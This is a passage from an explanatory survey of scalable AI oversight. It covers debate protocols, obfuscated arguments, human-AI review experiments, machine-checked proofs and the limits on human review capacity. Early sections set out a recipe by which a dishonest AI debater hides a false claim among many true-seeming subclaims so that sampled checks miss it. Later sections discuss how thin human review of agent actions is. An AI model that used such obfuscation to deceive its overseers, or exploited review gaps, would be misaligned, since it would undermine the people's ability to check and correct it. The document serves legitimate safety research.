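At least one of the first two claims must be false. But if X is chosen well, the honest debater can't tell which one to attack, because someone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. Repeatedly splitting the ranges leaves a huge number of claims, only one or two of which are false.

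The honest debater can say that the dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who samples steps will always find them correct in the honest argument and almost always in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could persuade the judge that the proof about the test is much easier to check than the factors are to find. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it is correct, while failing to find factors would not be good evidence that there are none. They worry more about arguments where there is no such difference, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

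They also give a general recipe. To argue for a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Nobody can tell which one is wrong without settling A. Splitting both claims the same way produces four claims, one of them wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks 50 of them has about a 5% chance of finding it.

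As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics puzzle they studied. In their examples, the only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every statement.

Honest arguments have the same problem, because they can be just as long and just as dependent on every part. Judges of the physics puzzles often needed at least 99% confidence in a final statement because small doubts about each statement compound. If an honest argument has 60 statements that must all hold, and their errors are independent, a judge who is 96% confident in each statement can be only 9% confident in the conclusion. With 99% confidence in each, the judge can be 55% confident in the conclusion, and reaching 90% requires 99.8% confidence in each. The agreement rates of expert reviewers outside mathematics are far below that.

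Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support a conclusion only if random checking would find a flaw in the argument if there were one, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. In 2025, Barnes was somewhat more hopeful about how often the problem would arise. She thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

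### One human judgement per debate

Two later lines of work ask how few human judgements a debate can use if its rules are well designed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making the first debater write out everything. In the simplest version:

1. The first AI writes out its entire argument, including the answer it expects a person to give wherever the argument calls for human judgement.
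2. The second AI points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. A person checks that step, and the verdict on it decides the debate.

The number of human judgements stays the same whether the argument has 100 steps or a million. The honest AI needs only slightly more computing effort than solving the problem would take, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These theorems rest on strong assumptions. Both AIs must be able to predict accurately what a person would say about any step. A person must be able to judge every step of the argument, and the AIs must be able to write the whole argument down.

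*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that last condition may fail. An AI might solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge, while the version they can judge is too long to write. Expanding only the step that the opponent disputes avoids writing the whole version, but it lets a dishonest AI bring back the obfuscation by filling its argument with steps whose truth neither AI can determine.

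People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second version that treats human answers as probabilities. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the opponent objects, raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and the first AI wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

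The number of judgements now grows with K², where K limits how far the final answer can move when people's answers change. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a given final answer can shift by at most K points. K is small when the final answer is an average over many people's answers, because a few mistakes hardly change it. K is large when the final answer depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one mistake reverses it. In the worst case, K grows as fast as the number of steps. The method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 30 for 1,000 steps.

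The number of answers needed on the disputed step doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. The written protocol sets it at 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150 × K. Even when K is 1, that is about 20 million answers, assuming a natural logarithm. This estimate isn't reliable, because according to the paper, the constants in its computer-checked proof are different and readers should trust those instead. But a large number is unavoidable at the precision the written protocol requires, because it must distinguish shares that differ by about a sixth of a percentage point. An ordinary survey would need about 360,000 answers to measure a share near 50% that precisely.

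Both versions also measure human effort in judgements, not minutes, and one judgement on the stone-tool step could still take an hour. The theorems define the human answer as correct.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tackle obfuscation directly. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate, first published in June 2025, goes like this:

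1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split. After the last round, a person judges the claim that is left.

Alice scores points when Bob's probabilities contradict each other from one round to the next, or contradict the person's verdict, in the direction she predicted. Suppose she splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one or two of them do, but not which, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 98% or 99%. Whichever range Alice picks, his probability is off by only one or two percentage points, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscating.

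The cost is that Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if:

**Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong**

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one wrong subclaim is enough to undermine it, so ρ is 10.

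With d rounds, training gets a useful signal after roughly ρ^d debates, each ending in one human judgement. If Bob instead picked at random from q subclaims per round, it would take about q^d debates. With three rounds, ten subclaims per round and ρ = 4, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals q and the saving disappears. Barnes made the same point in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for a general audience by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). The saving therefore doesn't apply to any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all of its steps.

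The method would also reject some correct answers, because Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. The guarantee covers the average question that the AIs train on, not every question. The proof's bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The theory is new and still changing. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

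Li and colleagues improved on this in October 2026. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with more revealing subclaims more likely to be picked. For every question, each run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ρ^d. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of catching a lie at that minimum rate.

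| ρ | Rounds | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | About 190 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,100 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

Two more rounds raise the number of runs 16-fold when ρ is 4, so splitting claims into ever smaller pieces takes a lot of work here too. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and using the answers can do substantially better on the same argument. Doing substantially better would require knowing something about how people judge, such as which kinds of questions they get right.

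A sound, stable argument therefore needs many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument is always possible with enough independent evidence, but leave open whether people can tell when evidence is independent. For example, if three laboratories date the layer of sediment where tools were found, all three results could mislead us about the tools' age in the same way, because the tools may have fallen in through a burrow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

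### Arguments that survive human error

All of these protocols still depend on the final human verdicts. If judges wrongly reject 4% of sound statements, 190 runs on a sound argument will produce about eight false alarms. Asking more people removes errors that vary from person to person, but not those that everyone makes.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to allow for errors that people share. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may also choose a rule that picks out up to that fraction of the questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if some argument for her claim holds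 up even after Bob's changes.

Suppose an argument claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. Bob has to change 17 answers to defeat it if 66 papers support the conclusion, but only one if 50 do. If ε is 10% of those 99 answers, the argument survives in the first case but not in the second. An argument that needs every step survives only if ε is too small for Bob to change even one answer. Keeping errors that rare would be a demanding standard, since expert reviewers in surgery disagreed often enough to imply an average error rate of at least 10%.

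The hard part is deciding which questions to count. If ε is 1% of the million questions that people might ordinarily face, Bob can change 10,000 answers, which may cover every question in the debate. Irving notes a similar safety risk, that debaters might steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong, even though people do well on ordinary ones. Counting errors over the questions that come up in debates avoids this mismatch, and researchers can see which questions come up after training the AIs. They would still have to assume a limit on how often people get those questions wrong.

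A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when no answer key exists. One reply suggested giving a sample of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time and comparing the answers, which would take more human effort. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the AIs can no longer make progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This finds roughly the highest ε at which the AIs are still useful, which may be too low to cover people's actual error rate.

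### Tests with human judges

These protocols are backed by proofs, but nobody appears to have tried prover-estimator debate or Irving's proposal with human judges. In a 2025 exchange with Barnes, Irving said his team hoped to see more experiments with people. He thought earlier studies of scalable oversight had been too small, or too weak in other ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and very high reliability as the standard. She thought aiming only for a statistically significant gain pushes researchers towards many low-effort, shallow examples.

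*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate more generally. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028), though they were still wrong about 42% of the time. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as the benefit transferring, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical evidence of a gain. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, which could help an organisation decide which verdicts to send to a second reviewer.

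## Does help from AI reduce the human time per step?

An AI model can search an excavation report in seconds, define a term, list the ways a tool might end up in old sediment, or argue that a step is wrong. Each of these takes some work off the reviewer, but the reviewer then has something new to check, because the model can make mistakes too:

**Time with help = time to read the help + time to confirm it + time left on the step itself**

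A reviewer who uses AI help without checking it saves the most time but also accepts any errors the model made. The value of each kind of help therefore depends largely on how quickly a person can check it.

### Finding the evidence in a court file

The clearest saving comes from work on debt cases in Los Angeles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for court staff who decide whether a company that bought an unpaid debt can win its case when the debtor never responds. The staff have to check files of about 55 pages against over a dozen legal requirements, such as evidence of who has owned the debt.

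The assistant first retrieves the pages relevant to a requirement, and the language model GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. Finally, the model marks the requirement as satisfied or not and cites the remaining evidence, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. A random half of the students had the assistant. They spent about 37 seconds on each requirement and were right about 94% of the time, compared with about 49 seconds and 88% for the other students. The reference verdicts came from a majority of three trained research assistants.

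The published rates for each requirement also give rough counts of misses and false alarms. Without AI help, students missed about 22 of 89 defects and objected to about 11% of the requirements that were met. With help, they missed about 14 defects and objected to about 6% of the requirements that were met. Six of the eight additional defects caught with help involved a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more than its original complaint did, so the evidence for fewer misses is weaker than the evidence for fewer false alarms.

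The students saved the most time where they had to search. Confirming the date of the last payment took 34% less time with the assistant. Tracing the debt from one owner to the next needs more reasoning and is the closest of the seven requirements to checking an inference. It took 18% less time with the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance, and both groups missed three of the six defects.

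The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. The students' 37 seconds per requirement added roughly one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had got right.

The assistant might not save the court any time. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, slightly less than the students needed to check seven requirements even with the assistant. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on these requirements. If the attorneys kept spending four minutes, any benefit from the assistant would have to come from catching more defects.

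Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without improving quality or measurably reducing it, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights point readers to the original words, but readers have to compare a summary with the whole document before relying on it. For oversight, the same accuracy in less time is a gain, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a rise in misses.

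### When the reviewer cannot confirm the answer

The law students could confirm a quotation by looking at the page, but a layperson who asks a model about surgery has no equally quick check. Even so, in an early experiment, people who could chat with a model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either people or the model did alone (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022).

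In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer chats, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the question if you know it and otherwise copying the model. A person using that strategy does better than either the person or the model alone, but never catches the model's errors on subjects the person doesn't know. The strategy can't explain the results on the study's other task, which asked about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. On that task, the number of messages had no relationship with accuracy.

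Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about questions that few laypeople could answer. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. A second group also read a short argument the model had written for each of the two possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, not statistically different from the model alone.

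People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of six things to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

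The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. The participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers in a few seconds.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One who accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". People who don't know what contrary evidence would look like can easily mistake its absence for support. The suggested questions did little to help participants find such evidence. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

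Participants did, however, move less strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so their research was somewhat informative. They were also laypeople, and experts may resist a bad explanation better. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might suggest better questions. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple forms of help.

The design of the court assistant suggests another remedy, which is to give reviewers explanations that let them check the evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which such explanations made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, while free-form explanations made them more likely to. An organisation could also hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has reached one, but the reviewer would then have to do the whole check unaided.

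Evidence from a wider range of tasks is also mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does, and the gains were in creating content. When the AI alone did better than the people alone, adding people usually made the result worse.

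### Critiques, opponents and flags

A written critique gives the reviewer a specific fault to confirm. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases where the error had arisen naturally.

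The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people into rejecting sound code. McAleese and colleagues found that teams of contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A code reviewer can often run a test to check whether a bug is real. If a critic reported a nonexistent burrow at the excavation site, the reviewer would have to check the excavation report, which would take 3 to 20 minutes per claim if this takes as long as other fact checks.

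A debate adds an opponent who has a reason to expose bad critiques. In a 2023 New York University experiment, judges who followed a debate reached 84% accuracy, higher than judges who heard from a single adviser (consultancy). Bowman reports in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. If reading time follows length, judges would have spent about a third less time on each question. That estimate leaves out the work of the human debaters, which would take computing time instead if the debaters were AIs.

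The comparison also favoured debate, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Recchia and colleagues argue for a harder comparison, in which the adviser gives the answer it thinks is right, so a judge who copies it scores as well as the model. They knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges beat that score with a leading AI model as the adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found a gain in 2026, but it compared judges' verdicts with their own earlier ones, which is an easier test.

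A verifier model can reduce the number of steps people check. Suppose a 1,000-step argument has ten flawed steps, and the verifier flags 80% of the flawed steps and 5% of the sound ones. People then check about 58 steps. At 16.5 minutes per step, the Salesforce rate, that takes 16 hours instead of 275. If reviewers miss 18% of the flaws they check, they will catch six or seven of the ten, compared with about eight if they had checked every step. They may do slightly better, because about one in seven flagged steps is flawed, compared with one in 100 in the full argument, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

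The drawback is that the verifier passed two flaws. A reviewer who checks 50 of the 942 unflagged steps at random has only about a 10% chance of coming across either one, so the organisation would have to measure the verifier's miss rate on other arguments whose flaws are already known. The verifier may also miss the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the argument. Omissions are probably one such kind, since the AI judges in the medical-notes experiment rarely caught them.

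### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Once a proof is translated into Lean, people no longer need to check its individual steps. A small program called the kernel checks every inference, so a longer proof takes more computing time to check but no more human time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and it is easy to get this slightly wrong. In Lean, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and a theorem about every object that meets certain conditions is trivially true if no object can meet them. People also need to make sure that the proof doesn't add assumptions, though software can list these.

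On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That left people with about 156 formal statements to compare with the original problems and about 216 results to check without a complete Lean proof.

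OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which were the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

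Reading these manuscripts is hard even for specialists. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One manuscript, which has a Lean proof, claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the answers to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for years and found much of that manuscript unclear or nonsensical. Seven weeks after the release, mathematicians had still not finished checking OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. His remarks appear in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

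Mathematicians checked two later results with Lean proofs much faster.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Yang–Mills existence |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 20 November 2026, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | 26 October 2026, by OpenAI |
| Length of the Lean proof | About 17 million lines | About 1 million lines |
| Who confirmed the formal statement | Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities | Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened |
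| When they confirmed it | One day later | 15 days after the announcement |
| Explanation for people | A 265-page draft by another mathematician, with gaps | 1,147 pages, which the physicists did not claim to fully understand |

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records how one mathematician at the University of Waterloo checked a proof of the generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the assumptions that the theorems depend on, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel. These checks finished by the next day without errors. He also had to explain why five formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalisation, but five theorems are far less to read than the proof's 17 million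 lines.

By then, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, had certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the original release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks of it took another day. Nobody published how many hours people spent on any of this, so the table shows only calendar days.

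Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI claimed to have proved that its equations make mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes the committee's job as confirming that the Lean code matched the problem. This probably took longer partly because mathematicians have had precise definitions of prime numbers and the functions behind the Riemann hypothesis for over a century, while it takes more work to define what it means for a theory like Yang–Mills to exist. The computers also took longer. OpenAI had a written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in the critical blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

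### A checked theorem is not a checked argument

A reviewer can't rely on a Lean proof of a theorem to check a step in a written proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A written "proof" factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The researchers asked an OpenAI model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that Lean accepted, but that proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it didn't expose the error in the written step.

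The researchers found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. One estimate in the paper uses four more derivatives of a function than the result does, but the Lean version uses five, so it is a weaker statement with a different proof. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers already suspected the first estimate when they asked GPT-6 Astra about it. In under three and a half minutes, the model gave the page of the paper and the lines of code where the two versions differed, which the researchers could then compare.

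Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Two proofs would be no problem for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a developer who wants to reward a model for sound reasoning, or a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, needs to know whether each written step is correct. People would have to compare every step with its formal counterpart, which again takes human effort that grows with the length of the argument.

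### Why this route is narrow for steps about the world

The stone-tool step is easy to write in Lean:

1. The tools lay in this layer.
2. The layer is two million years old.
3. Anything that lies in a layer is as old as the layer.
4. Therefore, the tools are two million years old.

The kernel would accept the conclusion at once, because it follows from the premises. But the third premise is false in general. A more accurate premise would be that an object is about as old as a layer if someone made it shortly before the layer formed and it has stayed in the layer since. The reviewer would then have to confirm both conditions at this site, and Lean can't help with that.

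The translation does help in two ways. It forces the author to write down the warrant, which the psychology students in von der Mühlen's study recognised only a quarter of the time. It also gives each term one definition, so a dishonest debater couldn't switch between readings of "the iceberg's displacement". But somebody has to confirm that each formal term fits the evidence behind it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, a problem they rank as harder than any that computers are known to be unable to solve. Their proof concerns the worst case, and most sentences are easier, but terms outside mathematics are usually less precise.

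A correct proof about a physical theory doesn't settle whether the theory describes nature. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match measurements very closely. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, thought a proof was unlikely to change how physicists work.

The court cases mix calculations with claims about the world. A debt is too old to sue over if the last payment was more than four years before the company filed its complaint. A computer can compare the two dates without error, but somebody has to establish when the last payment was, and the students spent their time on that. Suppose half of an argument's 100 steps are calculations that take a reviewer one minute each, and the other half are claims about the world that take 20 minutes each. Handing every calculation to a machine cuts the reviewer's total from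 1,050 minutes to 1,000, or about 5%.

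## How much reasoning by AI systems can people afford to check?

A full-time reviewer who spends 1,600 hours a year doing nothing but checking has 96,000 minutes to divide among steps:

**Steps checked per year = 1,600 × 60 ÷ minutes per step**

The table applies this to three checking times. The last column assumes that three people judge every step.

| Time per step | Steps per reviewer per year | Arguments of 1,000 steps per year | The same with three reviewers per step |
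|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 16,000 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 16.5 minutes (the Salesforce rate in mathematics) | 5,800 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 1,600 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Doctors needed about six minutes to check one medical fact. An hour is a reasonable guess for the stone-tool step, because confirming its two premises and looking up three possible omissions would take 15 to 100 minutes at the rates in earlier studies. These totals are upper limits, since reviewers also attend training, take breaks and tire.

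### How much there is to check

Code is the easiest kind of AI output to count, because much of it passes through GitHub, the website where most software developers store and share their work. Developers propose a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks public pull requests that carry the mark of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code. In late October 2026, its weekly counts for six agents, some of which are estimates, added up to about 2.1 million pull requests, including about 1.6 million from Claude Code.

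A pull request usually contains more than one step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the median AI-written pull request at the company it studied changed 66 lines, or about seven steps if every ten lines count as a step. The staffing figures below are calculated from Amplifying's count and these assumptions, with one reviewer per step.

| Steps per pull request | Reviewers needed at 6 minutes per step | Reviewers needed at 1 hour per step |
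|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,800 | 68,000 |
| 7 | 48,000 | 480,000 |

At $50 an hour, the checking in the bottom row would cost between $3.8 billion and $38 billion a year. GitHub's *Octoverse* reported over 180 million developers on the site in 2025, so even 480,000 reviewers would be fewer than three in every thousand. People could probably afford to check all of this code once.

The count leaves out private code, though, and covers only finished changes. An agent often reasons at length and abandons several attempts before it submits anything, and someone looking for signs of deception might want to read all of that too.

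The volume is also growing much faster than any workforce could. Developers pushed nearly a billion commits (saved sets of changes) to GitHub in 2025. By the middle of 2026 the site was processing 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These commits come from both people and AI systems. Spending six minutes checking each commit would have taken about 62,500 reviewers in 2025 and would take 875,000 at the 2026 pace.

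Some projects now limit what reaches their reviewers. GitHub acknowledged in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* that rapid growth in contributions had strained several communities, and it now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from some users.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company through a rapid rise in AI-written code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company encouraged staff to use AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

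Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same calendar month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times. They are more confident of the direction than the size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily.

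The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
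| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The absolute amount of careful review rose, even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. People wrote comments on about 39 of the first group and 65 of the second, which is 1.7 times as many from 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. So the extra work went into quick approvals or to machines. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 of the 100 to about 99 of the 310.

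Quality seems to have held, judging by the company's records. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some harm. Their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. And problems are less likely to be noticed and undone when fewer people are looking.

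The pressure on reviewers is likely to continue because a careful check costs more than the AI's work on a change. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. A reviewer paid $75 an hour costs that much in 15 minutes, so a careful one-hour check would cost about four times as much.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is in a similar position. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

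### Is a hard step just an expensive one?

Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. He thinks the main reason to want scalable oversight is that people lack the time to check everything an AI does. In the case he considers most central, a person could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions, but there are too many for anyone to understand them all. He accepts that an extremely capable AI could also do things too subtle for anyone to understand, which is how people often describe the problem. When time is the limit, an oversight method is useful if it produces better verdicts for the same money, or equally good ones for less.

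He uses "understanding" to mean being able to tell how good the AI's answer is, which doesn't require knowing the best answer. Suppose an AI fixes a bug and submits a pull request. To judge whether the fix is good and whether it hides a security hole, a reviewer can study the program, inspect the tests and read a log of everything the AI did. This might take a day, and few organisations would spend that long on each of thousands of fixes.

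Shlegeris gives two reasons for thinking that reviewers' time will be the limit in practice. An organisation has to oversee many actions, so it will never spend close to its whole budget on one of them. A project with 100 reviewers has 160,000 hours a year. If its AI takes ten million actions in that time, each gets about a minute of review, yet the project could spend 1,000 hours on a single suspicious action for less than 1% of its budget. He also expects much of the danger to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that the whole project would fail to catch, but very plausible that it could take one that a reviewer would miss in a minute.

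He distinguishes between having too few verdicts and getting them too late. An agent does nothing useful while it waits for approval, so slow review wastes time even when there are enough reviewers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is less hopeful, warning that on tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed, "human approval does not indicate correctness". Researchers can't measure directly whether a model is safe, so they measure something related, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and then judge what the result implies about its behaviour elsewhere. A reviewer with an extra week could recheck the experiment, but would still have no known correct answer to check that judgement against. If the judgement is too optimistic, a company might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

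Some steps can't be checked because the evidence no longer exists. Archaeologists destroy layers of sediment as they dig through them, so someone checking their report can't find a burrow that nobody recorded, however much time they spend.

Spending more time on a hard step helps only if the reviewer's accuracy keeps rising. The limited evidence on this is somewhat discouraging. Laypeople who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes each did no better than if they had copied them, and most of the mathematicians who accepted a disputed proof kept their opinion after seeing the objection. But neither group spent the days or weeks that Shlegeris has in mind, and an organisation could hire better reviewers than laypeople. His argument also applies only to models that aren't far beyond human ability, so even if it is right about most steps in the near future, it could be wrong about the few most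 important ones.

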